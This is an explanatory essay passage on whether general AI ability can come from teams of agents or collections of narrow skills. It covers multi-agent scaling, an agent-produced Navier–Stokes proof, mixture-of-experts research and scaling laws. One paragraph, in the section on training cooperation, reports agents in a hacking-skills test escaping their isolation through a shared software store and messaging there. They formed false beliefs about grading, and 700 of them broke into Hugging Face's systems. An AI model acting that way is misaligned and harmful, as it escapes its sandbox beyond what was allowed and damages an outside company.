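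The 45 percent figure is a rough estimate from a statistical model that explained only about 37 percent of the variation in results (R² = 0.373) on data held back from the fitting. The model was better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It picked the best design for 87 percent of the combinations outside the data used to fit it, while a random choice among five designs would be right 20 percent of the time.

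Teams do better when each agent only has to answer a question once. If three agents are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues mention that teams of five agents reached 89 percent on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Voting is harder when agents act in a changing environment, because they soon stop working from the same facts. Kim and colleagues cite one result in which agents' pictures of the situation overlapped by only 34 percent after ten interactions.

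### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures they found in teams of language models into 14 types. Their classification seems fairly dependable. People labeling the failures had an agreement score of 0.88, where 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means they always agree.

Imas and colleagues report that the teams of agents in this research failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. They group the causes into agents working at cross purposes, context lost in handovers, and faulty checking, all of which are also common in large offices. The failure rates are harder to interpret, because a single agent might also have failed at many of the same tasks.

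Anyone with extra computing power can run more agents on a problem or let one agent reason for longer. Ord compared these options in 2026. According to Imas and colleagues, that work and a study by Bertalanič and Fortuna show that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. So if longer reasoning raised a score by ten points, more agents might raise it by about five.

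Longer reasoning has a limit, though, because people have to wait for it. In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, describes adding agents as a way to do more thinking without waiting three years for an answer. He accepts that this approach is less efficient because no single agent has all the context.

Some of the inefficiency may come from using the same team for every job. Kim and colleagues cite a system by Zhang and others that chose a team design for each question and performed about as well as other systems at 6 to 45 percent of the cost. The system still has to identify the kind of question, which is a mild form of the orchestrator's problem.

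### Ten thousand agents and a proof

The largest collaboration among AI agents so far produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, despite its internal friction. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

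In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can. The fluid in their proof begins at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. It forms a whirlpool that spirals inward and stretches out as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

1. On September 1, OpenAI set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and several others. The agents ran on a new internal model and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Separate groups got different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, some asking for a proof that the flow always stays smooth and others for a proof that it can break down.
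2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and showed that those can break down.
3. OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model while the work was going on.
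4. The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started.
6. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

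The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) while working on Navier–Stokes. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, or roughly 36,000 words. So the agents seem to have done most of their thinking separately, although a short message can matter a great deal.

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that.

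The agents also built on the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine, the pair had found a way to stack an infinite series of well-behaved flows so that the combination breaks down. The outside force in their construction wasn't smooth enough to meet the conditions of the prize problem, which the agents had to fix.

Whether OpenAI also drew on other mathematicians' work is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had recently used AI models to solve a version of the Euler problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Bubeck replied that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by a totally different method, though its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar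 to the pair's. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It considers it unlikely that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule this out.

This run partly matches the sign that Tomašev and colleagues proposed for a patchwork AGI, which is that the network solves problems none of its members can solve alone. But the run covered only mathematics, and nobody knows whether one agent could have done the same work. People also chose the problems, moved the agents around and arranged for the groups to share ideas, so they did part of the coordinating.

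### How much the team contributed

Brown thinks the proof succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained a very strong general model, not because of teamwork between agents. He told Patel he wouldn't give the multi-agent system even 10 percent of the credit, according to the Chinese versions of the interview by 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*, and 程 (2026), in *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜*. Some press reports say "at most 10 percent", which is a slightly weaker paraphrase. Brown also thinks teams of agents attract too much attention because they are new and eye-catching.

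Brown works on such teams, so he has no obvious motive for playing them down. But his figure is only a judgment. He admitted that "we don't have very good science on multi-agent scaling" at this size, and 林 reports that OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent. Repeating the run with different numbers of agents would cost too much.

OpenAI has published measurements for teams of up to 16 agents. Brown said that on some benchmarks, four agents finish in half the time of one, at twice the cost, and that the pattern with 16 is similar but a little less efficient. The gain depends heavily on the task. Web searches are very easy to divide among agents and mathematics is fairly easy, but he doubts that 10,000 agents would help much in writing a novel.

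If every fourfold increase in agents kept doubling the speed, 10,000 agents would work 100 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed about 8,800 hours, or one year, to produce the proof, and would have used a hundredth of the computing. The pattern may well fail somewhere between 16 agents and 10,000. If it holds even approximately, though, the proof was possible because the model was strong enough, and using many agents meant it took four days rather than a year. It is hard to divide the credit between the model and the team in percentages.

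In most multi-agent systems, the agents take instructions from an orchestrator and often cannot consult one another or ask what an instruction means. Brown's group at OpenAI instead gave its agents a few basic tools, mainly the ability to message any other agent at any time, and trained them to cooperate. The agents worked out much of the organization themselves, including a hierarchy with something like middle managers, though they had presumably learned about such hierarchies from human writing.

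程 reports an example from Brown in which one agent announced an answer and another replied that it had found a different one. They went through each other's reasoning until they agreed where the mistake was, and one then told the rest of the team it was changing its answer. So agents can check one another without a central orchestrator, which may be why this loosely organized team was not overwhelmed by errors, as Kim and colleagues' independent teams tended to be. It probably also helped that going through the steps usually settles a disagreement in mathematics.

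This kind of cooperation is hard to train. Imas and colleagues, citing OpenAI's researchers, report that agents trained together readily fall back on working alone. Agents that do cooperate can also go wrong. In July 2026, during tests of hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. In the course of 70,000 messages, they built up false beliefs about how the test was graded, and 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brown blamed the model's faulty goals, not teamwork itself. But the agents had joined up without anyone planning it, and their mistake spread because they could message each other.

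### Joining narrow systems

All the evidence so far comes from teams of general models, often copies of a single model. It shows the overhead of coordination, but it doesn't test whether narrow systems can add up to something general. Kim and colleagues could compare a team with a single agent only because one agent was broad enough to attempt the whole job. AlphaFold can't begin a financial report, so a team of similarly narrow systems that finished one would clearly have done more than any member could alone. Copies of one model also lack the mix of different skills that gave Imas and colleagues' theoretical firm an advantage, but handovers may be harder between very different systems.

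The simplest way to join narrow systems is a router, which sends each question to one of them. Say there are ten specialists, each right 90 percent of the time in its own field and 20 percent outside it, and a generalist that is right 80 percent of the time in every field. If the router picks the correct specialist with probability *r*, the group is right with probability

0.9*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*)

The group outscores the generalist, which scores 80 percent, only if the router is right more than about 86 percent of the time. A router that is right 95 percent of the time gives the group a score of 86.5 percent. On jobs with five parts, the group would then succeed 48 percent of the time and the generalist 33 percent. But if each of the four handovers had a 10 percent chance of losing something essential, the group's success rate would fall to 32 percent, slightly below the generalist's.

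A router also can't answer a question that none of its specialists can answer. For that, the system has to combine their work. Yongliang Shen and colleagues tried this in 2023 with HuggingGPT, in which ChatGPT coordinated a large collection of narrow models. One request was for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose as a boy in another picture, followed by a spoken description. ChatGPT broke the request into steps, chose a model for each using written descriptions of the models, ran them in order and combined the results. One model could detect a pose, another could draw and another could speak, but none could have handled the whole request alone.

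This is evidence that narrow systems can do more together than separately. It is weaker evidence for the assembly view, because the orchestrator was a broad language model. When the researchers replaced ChatGPT with smaller language models, the planning got much worse even though the same specialists were available, as critics of the view would expect.

Margaret Li and colleagues removed the intelligent orchestrator in an experiment called Branch-Train-Merge in 2022. They copied a partly trained language model, trained each copy on a different subject, and let all the copies predict the next word together. Each copy's vote depended on how well it had predicted the text so far. For example, if a medical model had given the text four times as high a probability as a legal model, and the two started out equal, it would get 80 percent of the vote. If it then gave the word "patient" a probability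 of 0.3 and the legal model gave it 0.01, the combined probability would be

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.242

The routing here uses only multiplication and addition, so it requires no understanding of medicine or law. This is close to Barrett's picture of enzymes that each respond to the molecules that fit them. The combination predicted text better than a single model trained with as much computing. Copies trained on random portions of the text did much worse, so the specialization mattered. But predicting words is much easier to divide among specialists than running a hospital, and these specialists all started as copies of one broadly trained model.

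Engineers can also merge specialists into a single network by averaging their weights. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the same weight in two models, the merged model has

*w* = *aw*₁ + (1 − *a*)*w*₂

where *a* sets how much the first model counts. In 2024, Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI merged a model that was good at Japanese with models trained for mathematics in English. They used a trial-and-error search modeled on evolution to find the best mixture. The merged model solved mathematics problems written in Japanese much better than any of the originals could.

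The merger worked because all the originals were versions of the same general language model, so a given weight played a similar part in each. It combined two separate skills into one that nobody had trained, which seems to support the assembly view, but AlphaFold and AlphaGo have no corresponding weights to average. Both merging experiments therefore support a mixed picture, in which a broad learner comes first and the skills of specialists developed from it can be combined.

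A stricter test would use specialists with no common origin and an orchestrator too weak to do the tasks itself. It would compare the combined system with a generalist that had used the same total computing power, on tasks neither had been prepared for. If the combined system performed about as well as the generalist, its generality could not have come from a broad model inside it.

### General models with narrow tools

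Combining one general model with several narrow tools has worked best so far. Lean's proof checker is about as narrow as a system can be. It can determine whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before, but it can't suggest an idea or tell an interesting theorem from a dull one.

A proof checker such as Lean is very useful for long chains of reasoning. A proof with 1,000 steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, would be free of mistakes only 37 percent of the time. With a checker that catches every mistake, a model can keep correcting the proof until none remain. The proof doesn't even need to be readable to people. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him the "most horrendous" he had ever read, but by August 22 the pair had a version of their Euler result that Lean had verified.

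As Quanta Magazine points out, people still have to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the one mathematicians wanted to prove. Lean would accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement.

We can apply the earlier test of removing components. Without Lean, OpenAI's model could still have looked for a proof, or written a letter or a computer program, but people would have had more reason to doubt its mathematics. Lean would have nothing to check without a model or a person to write the proofs. The combined system's generality comes almost entirely from the model, and Lean adds reliability.

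Narrow tools are therefore most useful where an exact check is possible. Programmers can run tests on their code, and mathematicians can check proofs in Lean. A man deciding whether his elderly mother should move in has no such check, and he may not know for a year whether he chose well.

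## Whether a general model is itself a collection of narrow skills

When a language model works with a proof checker, nearly all the generality of the pair comes from the model, which raises the question of whether the model is itself a collection of narrow skills. If it contains a huge number of separate skills, its general ability does come from narrow parts, though training, not an engineer, combined them. The single-learner view fits better if the model uses a few broad abilities for nearly everything.

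### Experts that seldom match a subject

Many large models have mixture-of-experts layers, which contain smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. In an ordinary network, each layer applies all its weights to every token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) described layers with up to thousands of experts, only a handful of which ran on any one input. This design lets a model have far more weights without using much more computation per token.

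The layer's output is a weighted sum:

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the current token in its context, *E*₁(*x*) is the first expert's output, and *g*₁ is the weight that the router gives it. The router sets most of the weights to 0, so the layer can skip those experts. Suppose it gives one expert a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3. If the first numbers in their outputs are 2 and −1, the first number in the layer's output is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that several recent studies examine, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time.

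*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports little sign that the experts in Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, specialize by subject. The router chose experts in very similar proportions for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and papers written in the typesetting language LaTeX, and in only marginally different proportions for mathematics problems. The clearest pattern was in computer code, where the spaces that indent a line always went to the same experts.

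Training favors any division of work among experts that improves prediction, whether or not it follows school subjects. Developers usually add a penalty for using some experts much more than others. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives two reasons why an expert might end up with unrelated topics. The first is that topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. The second is the penalty, because when a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to keep them all in use.

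To test this, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick a given expert. (A feature is a pattern in the network's activity that people can usually describe in words.) They sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert specialized in one subject, all 20 of its features would fall into one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. The experts' features fell into about 11 groups, so each expert had only a loose theme.

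Developers can train experts to specialize more clearly by task. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), ordinary training spread each task across many experts, while a training objective that rewarded matching tasks to experts sent each task mostly to one. Accuracy was about the same either way. A network apparently doesn't need a division of labor that people would recognize, though it can work with one.

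Other researchers have found specialists by looking for smaller specialities. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes experts that do jobs such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and one that responds to the administrative geography of Iran. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each expert in the Qwen model contributes to each feature. In the layer it studies most closely, 87 percent of the features that one expert mainly drove concerned the programming language Java, compared with 2 percent for the other experts. Another expert handled geometry, but 36 of the 128 dealt with the form of a text, its language, or names and identifiers instead of a subject area. One expert was labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", the kind of unrelated pairing that Lasy and colleagues predict.

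Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, studied the same Qwen model and two others and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found a "standing committee" of two to five experts per layer that received up to 70 percent of the router's weight, whatever the subject. When they switched off the committee in a single layer of one model, its accuracy fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent, depending on the layer. This suggests that the model relies on the same experts across subjects. However, they normally recorded the router's choice only at the last token of a question, where multiple-choice questions probably look much alike. They also didn't test the effect of switching off equally busy experts outside the committee.

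The disagreement may come partly from treating the expert as the natural unit. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at individual neurons instead. For each kind of text, such as medicine or code, they picked out the most important 6.25 percent of the neurons. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent. So the model uses largely different neurons for different subjects, but they are scattered among experts that each serve several subjects. The overlap between subjects is also two to four times what chance would produce, so different subjects may share some mechanisms.

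A router faces a smaller version of the orchestrator's problem and seems to have the same weakness. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the router's choices with other sets of experts that would have used the same amount of computation. The router chose well for tokens the model was already confident about. For the uncertain tokens that decide whether a difficult piece of reasoning succeeds, it missed better combinations available in the same model.

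### Learning the most useful skills first

Experts are pieces of the architecture, and skills need not line up with them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge comes in separate units whatever its architecture. They call the units quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or the skill of continuing a numbered list, and a network either has it or doesn't. Training adds the most frequently useful quanta first. The chance that a random piece of text calls for the *k*th most useful skill falls as a power law:

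*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^(−(*α*+1))

If *α* is 0.083, text requires the tenth skill about 1/12 as often as the first, and the thousandth about 1/1,800 as often.

We can now work out how much a model with the first *n* skills still gets wrong. Some of its average penalty, or loss, will never go away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest comes from text that calls for skills the model lacks, so it is proportional to the sum of all the frequencies after the *n*th. For large *n*, that sum is close to a constant times *n*^(−*α*):

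loss above the minimum ∝ *n*^(−*α*)

Doubling the number of skills therefore multiplies the avoidable loss by 2^(−*α*). With *α* at 0.083, that factor is 0.944, so doubling removes less than 6 percent of the avoidable loss, and a model would need about 4,200 times as many skills to halve it. With *α* at 0.4, doubling removes 24 percent, and fewer than six times as many skills would halve the loss.

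The lower value comes from six language models of different sizes in the Pythia family. Michaud and colleagues measured how the loss fell with size and assumed that each skill takes up the same number of parameters. A seventh, larger Pythia model didn't fit the curve. The higher value comes from an artificial task with 500 subtasks, which they designed to satisfy their assumptions. Networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, yet the average loss fell smoothly. This is the most attractive part of the theory because it explains how steady overall progress can hide abrupt jumps in particular abilities.

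The theory fits real language less neatly. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 of the smallest Pythia model's predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same weights. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that group sizes fall with a slope of −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That result is compatible with the theory, but also with many others. Most individual predictions improved gradually as models grew, so the theory has to assume that each one depends on several skills. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

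Later work has kept the power law but revised the account of how networks learn. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from a mathematical model of the data distribution, but suggests that networks learn the skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the original model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training.

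Michaud and colleagues compare their quanta to the mindless agents in Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. If they are right, training builds something like the society that Minsky's students tried to build by hand. But the comparison is incomplete, because Minsky thought much of intelligence lay in how agents control one another, and the basic quantization model treats skills as independent.

### A bag of rules for arithmetic

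Arithmetic is a good place to look for separate skills, because we know what a general method would be. A child who has learned column subtraction can subtract numbers of any length. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) looked for a general method in four language models and found what they call a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers gave models problems such as 226 − 68 and replaced a neuron's activity with its activity on a different problem to see whether the answer changed. In the model they examined most closely, Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each later layer were enough to account for most correct answers. Each responded to a simple pattern. One neuron, for example, was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every answer in that range.

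Several such rules together can determine an answer, though none can alone. Suppose that one neuron favors results from 150 to 180, another favors results that end in 8, and a third favors results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 fits the third. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important neurons to rules of roughly this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. Accuracy presumably didn't fall further because other rules also applied to those problems.

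This is strong evidence that a model can do arithmetic with a patchwork of narrow rules, though the researchers had to decide in advance which patterns counted as rules. They also chose models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes column subtraction awkward. A current model can write out the columns, so it may follow a general method in its written work while still relying on rules of thumb for each step.

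Some of the rules also apply to more than one kind of problem. About 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the rest also mattered for at least one other operation.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku shares parts between tasks that are much less alike. They traced how it adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer, and another used the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The part that handled the last digit was also active when the model had to predict the publication year of a journal volume, which it could get by adding the volume number to a starting year. So although the method resembles another bag of heuristics, at least one part of it was also used outside explicit arithmetic problems. The same researchers asked the model for the opposite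 of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness in all three languages.

A rule about last digits is a very narrow skill, yet the model used it in tasks that have little else in common. A model could therefore consist of narrow skills and still use many of them across different tasks.

### Skills that need other skills

If skills were independent, developers could train a small network on only the skill they wanted. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this with an artificial task based on parity, which is whether a group of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each example had 64 digits, plus a few more that indicated which subtask to do. Four simple subtasks each required the parity of a separate hidden set of four digits, and a composite subtask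 required the parity of all 16 of those digits.

The researchers trained 40 networks on all five subtasks and 40 on the composite subtask alone. Twenty-seven of the networks trained on all five learned the composite subtask, usually within 200 million examples. None of the networks trained on it alone had learned it after two billion.

Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 digits still does no better than guessing, so its score doesn't show that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Once a network has learned the four simple subtasks, it only has to combine their answers, which is another parity problem with four inputs. Networks with two hidden layers did this much faster than networks with one, as we would expect if the first layer solves the simple subtasks and the second combines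 them.

So in practice, a network can learn some skills only alongside others. An engineer who wanted a specialist in the composite subtask would have had to train a slightly broader system first. This supports Ngo's argument that it is better to develop common abilities once, in a shared system, and it is hard to reconcile with the original quantization model, in which skills are independent.

This is only a toy task, though, and Michaud and colleagues call it "fairly contrived". They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a library of text. AlphaFold didn't either. The result also fits the assembly view better than it may seem to, because the networks could not learn the combination without practice at four narrower skills.

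Transfer between real tasks is less consistent. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the company Cohere found that adding computer code to a model's pre-training improved its reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 percent, compared with text alone. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models that had extra training in mathematical reasoning, and most of them gained little in other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more than models trained to imitate worked solutions. We would expect practice in mathematics to help more widely if a model had one general faculty of reasoning, but practice with code shouldn't have helped with ordinary language at all if the model's skills were all separate.

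### Trying to cut a skill out

A developer who can't train a specialist directly could train a general model and then remove what the specialist doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this too. They trained networks on two unrelated families of parity subtasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family. This often failed to remove the other family completely, as it would have if each family had its own neurons. Even when they pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining brought back part of the unwanted one. How entangled the two families were depended heavily on the random numbers each network started with, and in some networks they could be separated completely.

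This kind of entanglement can be undone. The researchers trained the networks further on the wanted skill while penalizing them for using many neurons. Afterwards they could prune more, and the unwanted skill didn't come back. The skills had become entangled because nothing in the original training discouraged it.

They then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, into a specialist in the programming language Python. Pruning it and retraining the remainder on Python worked better than training a new network of the same size on the same amount of data. Surprisingly, after a moderate amount of retraining, a model that had lost neurons at random was about as good as one that had lost the neurons that seemed least relevant to Python.

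The most likely explanation is that the model's knowledge of Python is spread very widely, so there is no set of Python neurons to keep. But retraining may also hide differences that pruning caused, and the researchers say that a more sophisticated way of choosing neurons might work better. They tested the pruned models only on Python, so we don't know how much knowledge of French or chemistry they retained.

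This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that different subjects rely on largely different neurons. They studied mixture-of-experts models, and Herbst and colleagues found that neurons in such models are more likely than those in ordinary networks to represent a single concept. A neuron can also be important to a subject and still be replaceable.

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes these models general. If their generality comes from a large set of task-specific circuits, transferring the relevant ones into a smaller network should in principle produce a strong specialist. If it comes from "a single unified algorithm", a narrow system as strong as a general one may be hard to make. Their pruning results don't settle this, because skills can be distinct and still be hard to separate.

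### Growing up together or meeting later

Parts that train together can adjust to one another throughout training, as the layers of the parity networks did. Without that adjustment, separately trained parts can conflict when developers join them. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that averaging the weights of two narrowly trained models, in any proportion, improved results in one field only by worsening them in the other. Merging a model that gives short answers with one that reasons at length produced a model with only one of the two habits. When each model had trained on a mixture of both goals before merging, the merged model kept both habits.

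Some developers therefore train the parts to work together. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), experts train separately on different datasets but also learn to coordinate. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) explains that FlexOlmo does this by keeping the original model and freezing the layers that all the experts share, so each expert learns to work with the same fixed components. The 2026 paper's own method merges experts trained separately in different fields under a small router that learns to coordinate them.

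*EMO* (2026) instead trains experts together in a way that lets them be used separately. Its router chooses a group of experts for each document, and every token in the document has to use that group. Since a document usually keeps to one subject, experts that work on the same subject should end up in the same group without anyone labeling the text. The aim is a general model from which a developer could take out the group for, say, biology and use it alone.

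The way parts are trained evidently affects how well they combine considerably. But the parts in *FlexOlmo* and *EMO* have the same design and share some layers, so these experiments, like the earlier merging experiments, provide little evidence about joining systems that have no common origin.

### Why good scores go together

Test scores seem to offer a way to detect a general ability without opening up the network. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a single general factor, *g*, contributes to every mental test. In its simplest form,

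score = *λ* × *g* + remainder

where *λ*, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on *g*, and the remainder is specific to the test. With standardized scores, two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Language models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, which implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) analyzed a different collection of results and found one factor that explained almost 70 percent of the variation, along with statistical support for up to two more factors.

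Studies don't fully agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found separate factors for language modeling and reasoning. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all the correlations between six major benchmarks were positive, but the one between writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions was only 0.04. Some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models, so that figure could easily be due to chance.

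Even a perfectly clear factor wouldn't show that one mechanism does the work. Han van der Maas and colleagues demonstrated this for people in 2006 with a model in which abilities help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her guess the meanings of new words. For two abilities, the levels that the child eventually reaches are

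*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *Mx*₂

*x*₂ = *K*₂ + *Mx*₁

Here *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the levels she would reach if the abilities didn't interact, and *M* is the strength of the help. If *M* is 0.3, a child with 10 for both *K*₁ and *K*₂ ends up with about 14.3 in each ability. If *K*₂ were 20 instead, her second ability would rise to about 25.3, and her first would also rise, to about 17.6. If *K*₁ and *K*₂ vary equally among children and are uncorrelated, the correlation between the finished abilities is still 2*M* / (1 + *M*²), or about 0.55. A psychologist who saw only the final scores could easily mistake this correlation for evidence of a common cause.

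An older explanation is closer to the idea of quanta. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear if every test draws on many small, independent elements. Suppose there are 1,000 separate skills that vary equally from person to person. If two tests each use 500 of them and share 250, their scores will have a correlation of 250/500, or 0.5, even though the skills themselves are uncorrelated.

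The general factor in language models may have an even simpler explanation. The 156 models differ enormously in size, age and training, and a bigger budget tends to improve everything at once. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children from four to fourteen because both increase with age. The quantization model would produce a very strong general factor for the same reason. If one network has learned the first 1,000 skills and another the first 10,000, the second will do at least as well on every test, even if each skill is entirely separate. Firms made up of specialists would also show a general factor if some could afford better specialists than others.

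The reverse mistake is also possible, because correlations between models can't reveal a mechanism that all of them share equally. Similarly, tests based on differences between people can miss an ability that every adult has.

Experiments are better evidence than correlations, and they are much easier to do with networks than with children. A researcher can train the same network twice, with and without one skill, and see what else changes. The parity experiment did this on a tiny scale, but doing it with a frontier model would mean paying for pre-training twice.

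## How far current methods have scaled toward general reasoning

Developers seldom need to repeat a pre-training run at full size, because they can estimate from small runs what a large one will achieve. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula for this in 2022. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a curve to the results:

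*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the loss, the average penalty per word fragment, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of fragments in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss from the part of text that nobody could predict. The second term is the loss added by having too small a network, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion fragments of text, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann's team used about the same computing power to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters, on 1.4 trillion fragments, and the formula gives a loss of 1.94. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with how the DeepMind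 group had fitted the formula's constants, but the general shape of the curve has held up.

Further improvement takes much more computing. Giving Chinchilla ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take 100 times the computing and lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.81. That halves the part of the loss that a better model could avoid. Some researchers quote perplexity instead, which is *e*^*L*, where *L* is the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely fragments the model is choosing between, and here it falls from 6.9 to 6.1.

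The formula has no term for reasoning. It uses an average that gives every fragment equal weight, although some matter far more than others. Suppose the solution to a physics problem takes 1,000 fragments and depends on the one where the writer decides to use the conservation of energy. If a model raises its probability for that fragment from 0.1 to 0.9, its average penalty falls by only 0.0022. The penalty would fall more if the model raised its probability for each of 100 punctuation marks from 0.90 to 0.93. A model can therefore get better at prediction without getting better at physics, and a large gain in reasoning may barely lower the loss.

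ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 on ARC-AGI-1, the first of the puzzle tests based on Chollet's ideas. GPT-4o, a much better model by almost any other measure, scored 5 percent in 2024.

### What developers scaled next

Later in 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on the same test. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering. It had also trained the model on ARC-AGI-1's public practice puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the format. When o3 used 172 times as much computing power to answer, it scored 87.5 percent, making about half as many mistakes.

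Since then, developers have put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better harnesses. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms, rather than extra computing power, have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best available at the time.

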